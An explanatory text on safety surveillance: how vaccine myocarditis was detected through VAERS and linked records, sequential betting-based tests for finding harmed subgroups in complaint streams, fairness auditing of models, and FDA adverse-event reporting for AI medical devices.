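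Checking every week increases the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on one look has roughly a 30% chance if analysts repeat it 50 times as data accumulate. A sequential test sets a stricter threshold to allow for the repetition. The Datalink has often used the maximised sequential probability ratio test (maxSPRT), which measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than no raised risk, using whichever relative risk above 1 fits best at the time. An older sequential test required analysts to choose one relative risk in advance and could perform badly if they guessed wrong.

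In the simplest version of maxSPRT, with O cases observed and E expected so far, the measure is

LLR = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

whenever O is larger than E, and zero otherwise. LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. The analysts choose a limit before they start, so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole surveillance period is 5%. If they plan to stop at ten expected cases, the limit is about 3.5. Suppose they have expected two cases so far. Six observed cases give an LLR of 2.6, which is below the limit, and seven give 3.8, which raises the alarm. An ordinary one-off test would already have raised it at six.

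For the COVID-19 vaccines, the Datalink used a simpler limit for the same purpose. A weekly result counted as a signal only if its p-value was below 0.0048, which kept the chance of a false alarm for each harm below 5% over two years. By late June 2021, after nearly 12 million doses, none of the monitored harms, including myocarditis, had crossed the limit in the main analysis.

An invented example shows how the total could hide the effect. The Datalink counted myocarditis together with pericarditis, inflammation of the lining around the heart. Suppose the two together normally affect 6 people per million in three weeks. After ten million doses, the comparison window would have 60 cases. Now suppose 200,000 of those doses go to young men and boys, and the vaccine causes 12 extra cases among them (60 per million), all in the first week. The risk window would then have 72 cases instead of 60,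 a difference that could easily be chance. But among young males in the first week, analysts would see about 12 cases when they expected fewer than one.

When the Datalink's analysts looked only at people aged 12 to 39 in the first week after a dose, they found heart inflammation at about ten times the comparison rate. They had reason to look there because doctors in Israel and the US military had already described such patients. The Datalink's main test did not discover the harm, but the Datalink strongly confirmed it without relying on voluntary reports.

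Analysts could test every age group and sex separately from the start, but this would mean more comparisons and fewer cases in each. Researchers later used VAERS reports of myocarditis after vaccination to try out a test designed to search for harmed groups.

Linked records also helped authorities decide which vaccine to recommend. *Cohort profile* describes the system in British Columbia, which joined vaccination data to hospital and emergency records. The odds of myocarditis were 2.78 times as high after Moderna's vaccine as after Pfizer's. The difference was larger among younger males and did not appear in women or people over 40. These analyses supported a recommendation that younger people get the Pfizer vaccine, so they could lower their risk and still be vaccinated.

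### The algorithm that missed it

The FDA also searched VAERS with an automated disproportionality method, which failed to flag myocarditis. An investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* made the failure public in September 2026. *When statistical models fail* (Fung, 2026) reports that the method, an empirical Bayes measure with shrinkage, produced no signals for the COVID-19 vaccines. Shrinkage was one reason. Another was that the vaccines accounted for more than 90% of VAERS reports during the pandemic, so they largely determined the expected count that their own reports were compared with.

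Suppose VAERS holds 100 reports of myocarditis, and two similar vaccines each account for 45% of all its reports. The method expects 45 myocarditis reports for each vaccine. Even if the vaccines caused all 100 cases, 50 each, each vaccine would have only 1.1 times the expected number. Statin reports masked venlafaxine's in the same way, except that here each vaccine's reports masked the other's. Observed-against-expected analysis avoids this masking by using the background rate from before the vaccines existed.

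The proportional reporting ratio had the opposite problem and raised alarms about very many events. Fung attributes this partly to the number of comparisons. The FDA could not have used either method to tell which alarms to take seriously.

According to the *BMJ* article, US officials knew that their method might be missing harms and suppressed warnings from experts. In *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris says that discouraging other methods would deserve "serious scrutiny". She adds that other analyses of VAERS and other safety systems did identify myocarditis in 2021, so one algorithm's failure does not mean that the whole system failed.

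### Why surveillance worked quickly

This discovery depended on several unusual conditions. First, health authorities knew how many doses each age group and sex had received. For most medicines, analysts have to estimate this from prescriptions or insurance claims.

Myocarditis was also easy to count. A blood test shows damage to the heart muscle, and 98% of the young patients with a recorded result had an abnormal one, so doctors could distinguish the condition from ordinary chest pain. Myocarditis is also normally so rare that a hundred extra cases per million doses stood out, unlike the extra cases of suicidal thoughts among teenagers on antidepressants.

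The timing of the cases also made the harm easier to detect. After a second dose, 90% of cases began within a week, most often on the second or third day. Cases unrelated to the vaccine would have been spread evenly over the following weeks. If myocarditis had taken a year to develop, nearly everyone in the Datalink's comparison window would have been at risk as well.

US clinicians were legally required to report serious events after COVID-19 vaccination, including any that led to hospital admission, whether or not they blamed the vaccine. Nearly all the young patients with heart inflammation were admitted, so their cases had to be reported. Regulators, doctors and journalists were also watching these vaccines more closely than almost any earlier product. Several countries were vaccinating at once, so a warning from Israel could reach American doctors before most American teenagers had been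 vaccinated.

Even so, as with codeine, the analysis could only cover traits that had been recorded. Race and ethnicity were missing from so many reports that Oster and colleagues did not calculate separate rates for racial and ethnic groups, and they did not know who had already had COVID-19.

### How people misuse raw counts

Anyone can download VAERS reports, and many people have presented the totals as counts of vaccine injuries. The biostatistician Jeffrey Morris pointed out in an interview with Undark (2025) that VAERS received far more reports of almost everything in 2021, including sunburn and broken bones. Hundreds of millions of doses, publicity and the duty to report would all have increased the count, even for events that the vaccines could not cause.

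Deaths are especially easy to misread. If children receive 40 million doses and 200 per million children die of all causes each year, about 150 will die within a week of a dose by coincidence. To show that the vaccine caused some of the deaths, investigators would need a death rate above the expected one or clinical evidence from individual cases. IFP (2026), a news service at New York University, reported on an FDA memo in which Vinay Prasad, who led the agency's vaccine centre, attributed at least 10 of 96 child deaths in VAERS to COVID-19 vaccination. The memo offered no clinical evidence, so outsiders could not check the claim, though the vaccines may have caused some of the deaths.

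Regulators have used small numbers of reports well. In July 1999, the CDC described VAERS reports of 15 infants whose bowels had become obstructed after they received RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine. The agency recommended postponing further doses while it investigated, according to *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants confirmed the risk, and the vaccine came off the market.

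Morris warns that records from active surveillance can also mislead if analysts simply compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people. He criticises the "blatantly flawed" methods of nine studies from 2015 to 2018, in which David Geier, now a data scientist at the US health department, used Datalink records to report large increases in autism and other conditions after hepatitis B vaccination.

### Changes to the American systems in 2025 and 2026

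On 8 October 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced several measures on vaccine injuries. They include a clinic at the National Institutes of Health for people who report health problems after vaccination, a requirement that electronic health records capture such problems, and an update to VAERS. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reports that the department also proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries.

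Easier reporting could reduce the large share of cases that VAERS misses. But the physician Jake Scott objects in a CIDRAP article that the payments and the clinic would collect people's suspicions without verifying them, so recorded injuries would rise even if real injuries did not. The payments would also make reports from before and after the change hard to compare. Analysts could reduce these problems by checking cases against a definition, as the CDC did for myocarditis, and by using health records to calculate how many cases to expect.

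A federal court order has kept the committee that reviewed myocarditis in June 2021 from meeting to make recommendations. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of the committee's members and appointed new ones, many of whom shared his opposition to vaccines. In March 2026 the court found that he and his department had broken the law in reshaping the committee.

There have also been disputes over active surveillance. CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe* reports that the FDA held back studies by its own scientists, including one of COVID-19 vaccines in people aged 65 and over that a journal had already accepted. The agency said it acted to protect the integrity of its scientific process.

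Some of the CDC's public databases are no longer updated on schedule. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a study published in January 2026 examined 82 CDC databases that had normally been updated every month and found unexplained pauses in 38, of which 33 concerned vaccination. If the missing data include the number of doses each age group received, outside researchers will have difficulty repeating the calculation that revealed the risk to teenage boys.

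## A statistical test for harmed groups, tried on vaccine reports and mortgage denials

American officials could confirm the risk to young men because VAERS collected reports of heart inflammation and the CDC knew how many doses each age group had received. Software that decides on loans or job applications can also harm some groups more than others, but an applicant cannot tell from one rejection whether it is part of a pattern. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) proposed collecting reports about such systems much as regulators collect reports about drugs. Their test examines the reports as they arrive and raises an alarm when one group sends too many. They tried it on VAERS reports of heart inflammation and on simulated complaints about mortgage denials.

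### What the test compares

Each report comes from a person with recorded traits, such as age and sex. The analyst lists the groups to test in advance. Groups can overlap, so a 20-year-old man may count as a man, as someone aged 18 to 29, and as a man aged 18 to 29. The test looks for groups where

share of reports > β × share of users

and the analyst chooses β (beta). If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test looks for evidence that more than 20% of reports come from that group.

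Unlike disproportionality measures, this test needs reports about only one product, which helps when the database contains nothing comparable. However, it can only find differences between groups. If a product harms every group equally, no group sends more than its share of reports, and the test flags nothing, however many people complain. It can also miss harm to a very large group. A group with half the users can send at most all of the reports, which is twice its share, so the test could never flag it with a β of 2 or more.

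### Checking after every report

If three of the first five reports come from a group with 10% of users, that may be chance. The test therefore needs a margin for chance that allows for analysts checking again after each new report. Dai and colleagues offer two versions.

One version keeps a running count of each group's reports and compares it with a rising threshold. After t reports, the threshold is

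t × β × (share of users) + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(k × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

where k is the number of groups and α (alpha) is the permitted chance of any false alarm. The first part is the number of reports the group could send without exceeding β times its share, and the rest is the margin. Setting C to ½ guarantees the false-alarm rate after any number of reports, because ½ is the largest standard deviation a yes-or-no outcome can have. A smaller C, calculated from the group's size, gives a narrower margin, but its guarantee holds only approximately and only once many reports have arrived. With the smaller C, Dai and colleagues therefore allowed no alarm before a minimum number of reports.

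Suppose there are 29 groups, α is 10%, β is 2, and one group has 10% of users. With the cautious margin, that group must send at least 43 of the first 100 reports to trigger an alarm. After 1,000 reports it needs 275, or 27.5%, since chance affects the share less in larger samples.

The other version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. In the same example, the largest bet the test allows multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 if the report comes from the group and by 0.8 if it does not. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If more than 20% do, the gambler can expect to make money. An algorithm sets the size of each bet using only the reports that have already arrived.

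The gambler's money measures the evidence against the assumption that the group sends no more than β times its share. Statisticians call this kind of measure an e-value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the assumption being tested is true.

Analysts can look at this total as often as they like. A fair game yields no profit on average, so the gambler's chance of ever reaching £10 is at most 10%. If it were higher, the gambler could quit on reaching £10 and finish with more than the starting £1 on average. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however many reports arrive. Clinical trials often divide the permitted false-alarm risk among planned looks at the data. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that with e-values, the threshold stays the same no matter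 when or how often anyone looks.

Testing many groups creates more chances for a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk equally among the groups. With 29 groups, the gambler has to reach £290 instead of £10. Because winnings compound, the number of reports needed grows much more slowly than the target. If half of all reports come from the group in the example, the gambler typically needs about 13 reports to reach £10 and a little over 30 to reach £290. Testing ten times as many groups would add about 13 more reports.

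### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

An alarm shows that a group sends many reports, which is not the same as suffering more harm. The connection between the two follows from the definitions. A group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reports per user divided by the reports per user overall. Each of those rates is the number of harms per user multiplied by the number of reports per harm, so

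share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk here is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate among all users. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports, including mistaken ones, per real harm, divided by the same ratio for all users.

Suppose β is 1.75, and the analyst is confident that no group over-reports by more than 25%. Any group the test flags must then have a relative risk of at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. An analyst can also start from the relative risk that would be unacceptable and multiply it by the largest plausible over-reporting factor to get β.

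| Relative risk | Relative reporting | Share of reports / share of users | Does it exceed a β of 1.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The second row is the most worrying because low reporting cancels out the extra harm, as in the earlier example of a drug reaction in children, and the group sends exactly its share of reports. More reports would only make the analyst more certain that the shares are equal. Lowering β would not help unless it fell below 1, and then the test would flag groups that send fewer reports than average.

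Reporting rates do differ this much. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) used law enforcement cases to compare the people who complained with the people who had been victims. Consumer Action's *New report* (2018) quotes its finding that, relative to their rate of victimisation, people in heavily Black areas were 44% less likely to complain and people in heavily Hispanic areas 36% less likely. If a group reported 44% less than average, its relative risk would have to exceed 3.1 before its reports exceeded a β of 1.75.

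Requests to New York City about local problems show a similar pattern. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) estimated how often residents report an incident when one happens, and found higher rates in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger share of white residents.

The direction of reporting bias can depend on where people complain. In a later study of millions of complaints, Raval found that Black and college-educated areas sent many more complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau than to the Federal Trade Commission or the Better Business Bureaus. Those figures count complaints per resident, so they may partly reflect more harm. Still, a correction worked out for one reporting system may not suit another. Reports do not show how many harmed people stayed silent, so measuring relative reporting rates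 requires outside information, such as a list of known victims.

### The myocarditis reports

For the vaccine experiment, Dai and colleagues ran the test on VAERS reports about COVID-19 vaccines that mentioned myocarditis, in the order the reports had arrived. They defined 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm. They estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from CDC vaccination figures. These figures gave age and sex only separately, so the researchers multiplied the two shares, for instance the share aged 12 to 17 by the share who were male.

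The table shows how many reports the test needed before it flagged each group, and the date in 2021 on which that report arrived.

| Group | β | Running count, approximate margin | Running count, cautious margin | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–29 | 2.0 | 34 (22 Feb) | 69 (28 Mar) | 61 (23 Mar) |
| | 2.5 | 49 (10 Mar) | 74 (31 Mar) | 69 (28 Mar) |
| | 3.0 | 70 (30 Mar) | 111 (20 Apr) | 80 (5 Apr) |
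| Boys 12–17 | 2.0 | 256 (10 May) | 530 (30 May) | 241 (8 May) |
| | 2.5 | 302 (15 May) | 546 (1 Jun) | 259 (11 May) |
| | 3.0 | 324 (18 May) | 612 (6 Jun) | 302 (15 May) |

The FDA added its warning on 25 June, so every version of the test flagged young men at least nine weeks earlier and boys at least two and a half weeks earlier. The alarms for boys came later largely because those under 16 could not get the vaccine until May. The betting test's alarm for boys on 8 May must have depended almost entirely on 16- and 17-year-olds.

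The order of the reports could have made the test look unusually fast or slow, so Dai and colleagues also shuffled them 100 times. With a β of 2, the running count with the approximate margin flagged some group within 100 reports in every shuffle. The betting test did so in about 80 shuffles, and the cautious running count in about 20. Leaving out the correction for testing many groups made only a modest difference.

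However, the real delay in 2021 was only partly statistical. Dai and colleagues knew which harm to look for when they ran their experiment, and nobody knew that at the time. They suggest that the case studies published in early 2021 could have prompted someone to run the test on myocarditis. But the first reports from Israel came only in April, when most versions of the test had already flagged young men. To get an alarm on 22 February, officials would have had to be running the test on myocarditis for some other reason, or on every harm in the database.

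Testing every harm would not need many more reports. With 10,000 kinds of event and 29 groups each, the gambler would have to reach £2.9 million instead of £290, which takes about 50 more reports in the earlier example. The greater problem would be true but uninformative alarms. Older people have more heart attacks than younger people, with or without a vaccine, so they would send more than their share of heart attack reports. The correction for multiple groups would not prevent these alarms, because it protects against coincidences and the difference between the age groups is real.

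Myocarditis has the same problem, because its background rate is higher in young men than in most people. Even a harmless vaccine might have come close to triggering an alarm for young men at a β of 2. The actual excess was far larger, so the alarm was correct, but the CDC's comparison with background rates was needed to show that the vaccine was the likely cause.

Dai and colleagues instead chose β by assuming that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports, and by treating any rate of myocarditis above zero as unacceptable. Under those assumptions, an alarm at a β of 2 implies only that some of the group's reports describe real cases. They note that an analyst could use background rates instead, but would then have to work out again how differences in reporting affect the result.

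The test also needs an accurate size for each group. Its basic form uses a fixed share of users, but the share of vaccinated people who were young rose in early 2021 as more of them became eligible. An analyst who used a share from later in the campaign would overestimate young men's share in February, and the test would react too slowly. Dai and colleagues say that analysts can adapt the test to changing shares if someone tracks them. Like Oster and colleagues, they could not compare racial groups.

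### The mortgage denials

The mortgage experiment, a harder test of the method, was based on a 2021 investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which had found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints from rejected applicants could have revealed such disparities sooner. They used applications to three of the largest lenders, including about 183,000 denials, and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. They left out any group with less than 0.1% of applicants.

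They counted a denial as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning their debts were low relative to their income. Nobody had collected complaints, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. In one, every rejected applicant complains. In another, applicants with healthy ratios complain 90% of the time and those with the worst ratios 10%, so most complaints come from people with better grounds to complain. The third reverses this, so most complaints come from applicants a lender might reasonably have rejected.

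For each setting, they ran the test on 100 random orderings of the complaints. The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm and, in brackets, the average relative risk of the group flagged first.

| β | Who complains most | Running count, approximate margin | Running count, cautious margin | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Healthy ratios | 85 (1.62) | 2,002 (1.67) | 638 (1.70) |
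| | All equally | 69 (1.59) | 1,546 (1.60) | 519 (1.65) |
| | Poor ratios | 60 (1.50) | 1,065 (1.53) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.6 | Healthy ratios | 886 (1.68) | 11,755 (1.73) | 4,157 (1.82) |
| | All equally | 586 (1.69) | 7,410 (1.72) | 2,714 (1.75) |
| | Poor ratios | 271 (1.05) | 4,668 (1.72) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | Healthy ratios | 4,959 (1.74) | No alarm | 16,425 (1.98) |
| | All equally | 2,703 (1.72) | 29,751 (1.73) | 9,977 (1.89) |
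| | Poor ratios | 935 (1.58) | 14,072 (1.73) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Some runs at a β of 1.8 raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. When applicants with healthy ratios complained most, the cautious running count raised no alarm in any of its 100 runs, and the betting test failed to raise one in a single run. When everyone complained, the cautious count raised no alarm in 24 runs.

A small change in β made a large difference because the number of reports needed depends on the gap between a group's actual share of reports and the share that β allows. For the running count, the number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of that gap. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and 2% of complaints, the gap is 0.8 percentage points at a β of 1.2 but only 0.2 at a β of 1.8, so the higher β requires about 16 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β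 and raising it later to see how severe the harm is. Rerunning the test on the same data in this way is statistically valid.

The test raised alarms later when most complaints came from people with good grounds than when most came from people with weaker grounds, but the groups it flagged were usually worse off. The clearest failure is the entry of 1.05, where the first group flagged was on average only 5% worse off than applicants in general. Since this is an average over 100 runs, some of the flagged groups may have been no worse off.

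That failure shows how much the test depends on its assumption about reporting. If no group over-reports by more than a third, a β of 1.6 should guarantee a relative risk of at least 1.2. But when people with poor ratios complained most, one group sent 2.7 times as many complaints per real harm as the average. At that rate, a β of 1.6 guarantees only a relative risk of at least about 0.6, and a group with a risk that low would be better off than average. Dai and colleagues could calculate the 2.7 because they had simulated the complaints, but an analyst with real complaints would have to guess that figure.

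Another difficulty is the definition of harm. Dai and colleagues calculated relative risk from the share of all of a group's applicants who had healthy ratios and were denied, so a group's relative risk can be high simply because many of its applicants have healthy ratios. If 60% of one group's applicants have them, against 40% overall, and lenders deny 10% of such applicants both in the group and overall, the group's relative risk is 1.5 even though lenders treat it no differently. A group in which few applicants have healthy ratios could face discrimination and still have a low relative risk. To test for discrimination, an analyst would need to compare denial rates among applicants with healthy ratios, and would therefore need to know how many such applicants each group had.

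### Why small groups take longer

If two groups are harmed equally, the test will usually flag the larger one first. Suppose one group has 10% of users and another has 1%, and both send three times their share of reports. With a β of 2 and 29 groups, the test would need about 200 reports in total to flag the larger group and about 2,600 to flag the smaller, even with ideal bets. Those totals include similar numbers of reports from the groups themselves, about 60 from the larger and 77 from the smaller, but the smaller group takes longer to produce them.

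If 94% of cases go unreported, as in the median study of drug reactions, those 77 reports correspond to nearly 1,300 injured people. The test may therefore raise an alarm after relatively few reports but only after many people have been harmed, especially in the subgroups that most need this kind of surveillance.

The running count with the cautious margin is particularly bad for small groups, because its margin does not shrink with the size of the group. With β set to 2, a group with 1% of users would need to send 95 of the first 1,000 reports, almost ten times its share, to be flagged. The approximate margin lowers this to 41, but makes the risk of a false alarm less certain. The betting test was the best compromise in the mortgage experiment, since it kept its guarantee and needed far fewer reports than the cautious count.

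Every version of the test can flag only groups that someone has listed. These groups don't have to be demographic; Dai and colleagues suggest listing batches of a medicine, for example, so that a manufacturing fault would show up as one batch with too many reports. But nobody could have listed the children for whom codeine was most dangerous, because their genetic trait was rarely recorded.

### Tests that see every decision

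An auditor who can see all of a system's decisions does not have to rely on complaints. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues had earlier designed a betting test for this situation in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023). The auditor receives a stream of the model's predictions for each of two groups, and the gambler bets on the difference between the two groups' predictions. If the model gives both groups the same average prediction, the game is fair. If the averages differ, the gambler's money tends to grow, and it grows faster when the difference is larger.

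The researchers compared the betting test with the usual practice of collecting a batch of decisions, running a standard test and repeating it on the next batch if it finds nothing. On data about credit, income and health insurance, repeated testing without a correction produced far more false alarms than it was supposed to. Correcting for the number of batches usually kept false alarms within the intended limit but made the standard test slower than the betting test. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, as might happen when a company updates its software.

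Because this method does not depend on who complains, it would catch the group that is harmed twice as often but reports half as readily. But it requires data on the model's decisions and people's traits, and a company may refuse to provide either. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies auditors who can obtain a model's outputs only one query at a time. *KAISEN* (2026) monitors hospital risk models for growing gaps between groups of patients, using a running total of deviations known as CUSUM, but calls this work "an initial probe".

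These audits can only find harms that appear in the data the auditor receives. A lender's records show whom it rejected, but an auditor cannot tell from a chatbot's outputs whether a user later harmed themselves. Somebody would have to report the harm or link the conversations to medical records.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) tries to speed up tests of many groups. The Bonferroni correction uses only the strongest evidence from any one group, so the paper instead combines the gamblers' winnings across groups. Multiplying the winnings is very fast when most groups are affected. In a simulation with 250 groups, it raised an alarm within about 50 steps when 75% of the groups were affected. When only 1% were affected, it had raised none after 1,000 steps, because the unaffected groups' losing bets cancelled the evidence. Averaging the winnings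 worked about as well as Bonferroni in that case. The final test puts half the money on the product and half on the average, so it does nearly as well as the better of the two whether few or many groups are affected.

When a harm is confined to one small group, the combined test is no faster than the method Dai and colleagues already use. It also shows only that at least one group is affected, not which. It requires an observation from every group at each step, but complaints come from one person at a time.

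For most AI products, the shortage of suitable reports is a bigger obstacle than the choice of test. The best-known collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, consist mainly of news articles, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD's monitor can also record one incident several times when articles about it appear weeks apart. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three such collections, and found none that a child had described directly. A group's share of these entries depends heavily on what journalists and lawyers choose to pursue, so the test could not use it to estimate a rate of harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a later paper from the team behind the test, argues for systems that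 collect reports from individuals and analyse them together.

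## Side-effect reporting for AI medical devices

Most collections of AI incidents depend on news coverage, but companies that sell AI medical devices in the United States must by law report harm to the FDA. The agency keeps these reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE), along with reports on every other kind of medical device. An AI product, such as software that looks for strokes on brain scans, counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The rules normally don't cover a general chatbot, even if people ask it about their symptoms.

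### Who must report, and when

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the duties.

| Who | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction likely to do so if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
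| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | A malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or other care facility | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or other care facility | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals do not have to report device malfunctions that don't seriously injure anyone. The FDA usually depends on the manufacturer to report these malfunctions, and the manufacturer depends on hospitals to disclose them voluntarily. Patients and individual clinicians can also report voluntarily through MedWatch.

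The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. These reports have the same gaps as drug reports, including under-reporting and no count of how often each device is used, as FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* acknowledges. The database has fields for the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, so analysts could search it for harmed subgroups if reporters filled in those fields.

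Some manufacturers may send quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of separate reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study of summary reports on devices of all kinds. About 11% of the reports were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. In 38% of the reports, the manufacturer had entered "insufficient information" as the device problem.

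RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA planned to move MAUDE into its new platform, AEMS, by the end of May 2026. The old data files remained available after that date, since The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) in August. Moving the reports to AEMS will not fill in their missing details.

### What the database holds on AI

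*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of MAUDE's reports on AI devices. The FDA had authorised about 950 such devices by August 2024. The study's final dataset covered 823 of them, cleared from 2010 to 2023, and 943 reports. The FDA's files contain about 16.7 million device records for the same years, so AI devices accounted for roughly one record in 18,000. The count may be low because AI devices cause little harm, since most of them help doctors read medical images. It could also be low because doctors and patients seldom recognise the devices' mistakes.

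Two products accounted for 63% of the reports. One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes in patients' samples, and most of its reports concerned misidentified microbes. The other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, and its users mainly reported wrong readings. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but in their table the four most-reported types of device account for only 82%.

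These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Their manufacturers may have been more diligent than others about reporting, and some users of the glucose monitor had made mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again.

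Many reports lacked basic facts, and more often than reports on devices in general.

| Information | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from device reports in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The counts given for the second row work out to 65% for AI devices, not 73%.) The missing locations matter especially for AI because a tool may work well in the hospitals where its developers tested it but badly in one with different patients.

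The information that reporters did enter could also be misleading. Two reports were labelled "death", but in each case the family had said the death was unrelated to the device or had given no sign that the device was involved. In another case, a hospital patient had a negative result from software that analyses blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a scan led doctors to discover that the result had been wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury but concluded that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

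### Why a wrong prediction rarely becomes a report

The chest pain exposed that error, but many wrong predictions never become obvious. Suppose a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from this case alone whether the tool malfunctioned, because it also implied a 20% chance of no disease. If the tool gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are clearly much too high. But the doctors who treated those patients one at a time would have no single event to report.

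A tool's predictions can also be right on average but wrong for a subgroup. Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a complication, and 200 of them develop one. A check on all 1,000 patients would find nothing wrong. But if 38 of those 200 belong to a subgroup of 100 people, the subgroup's risk was 38%, almost twice what the tool predicted, while everyone else's was 18%.

Better categories would help only a little. Many of MAUDE's standard terms describe physical faults such as breaks, leaks and flat batteries, but reporters already have a term for a wrong output. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, an incorrect or imprecise result was the second most common problem in device reports from April to August 2026, with about 157,000 entries, after an implant's failure to fuse with the bone. Reporters can't report that a tool is wrong more often for one group than another,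 because each report describes one event and that difference appears only when someone compares many patients.

An AI tool can also get worse without malfunctioning. A hospital may start using it on older patients than those in its training data (covariate shift), or the relationship between symptoms and disease may change (concept drift). Neither counts as a reportable event. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes in a tool's training data or conditions of use, and that regulators ask for results by demographic group.

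Serious problems may reach the FDA without leaving a public report. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 826 of the devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 with no report or notice. The researchers matched records by device and company name, so they may have missed some.

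Of the devices with a published clinical performance study, 2.6% were later recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. Most of that gap may reflect other differences between the devices, since the estimated effect of having no study was small and uncertain after adjusting for them.

### Children and other groups missing from the tests

Even when manufacturers run studies, they rarely publish results for particular groups. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) found clinical performance studies for 505 of the same 903 devices. Only 29% of those studies gave results by sex, and 23% addressed age groups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found that the FDA's public documents gave the race or ethnicity of the people studied for only 3.6% of 692 devices.

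Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Most of the studies were observational, with few subgroup analyses, and they often excluded vulnerable groups.

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data points to growing age bias in biomedical AI* (Hua, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17% of FDA-authorised AI devices are labelled for use in children. Companies may have tested a smaller share separately on children, since a label can cover children without giving results for them. The researchers also reviewed 181 public collections of medical images, which developers often use to build such tools, and children made up just under 1% of the data.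 When the researchers tested adult-trained chest X-ray models on children's images, the models raised more false alarms the younger the child was.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults for the interpretation of pediatric chest radiographs*, tested commercial chest X-ray software made for adults on 2,273 images of under-18s. It detected 67% of the abnormalities that a paediatric radiologist had found. The figure rose to 86% when the researchers excluded both children aged two and under and findings of an enlarged heart. A healthy baby's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so software that has learned adult proportions can mistake it for an enlarged one.

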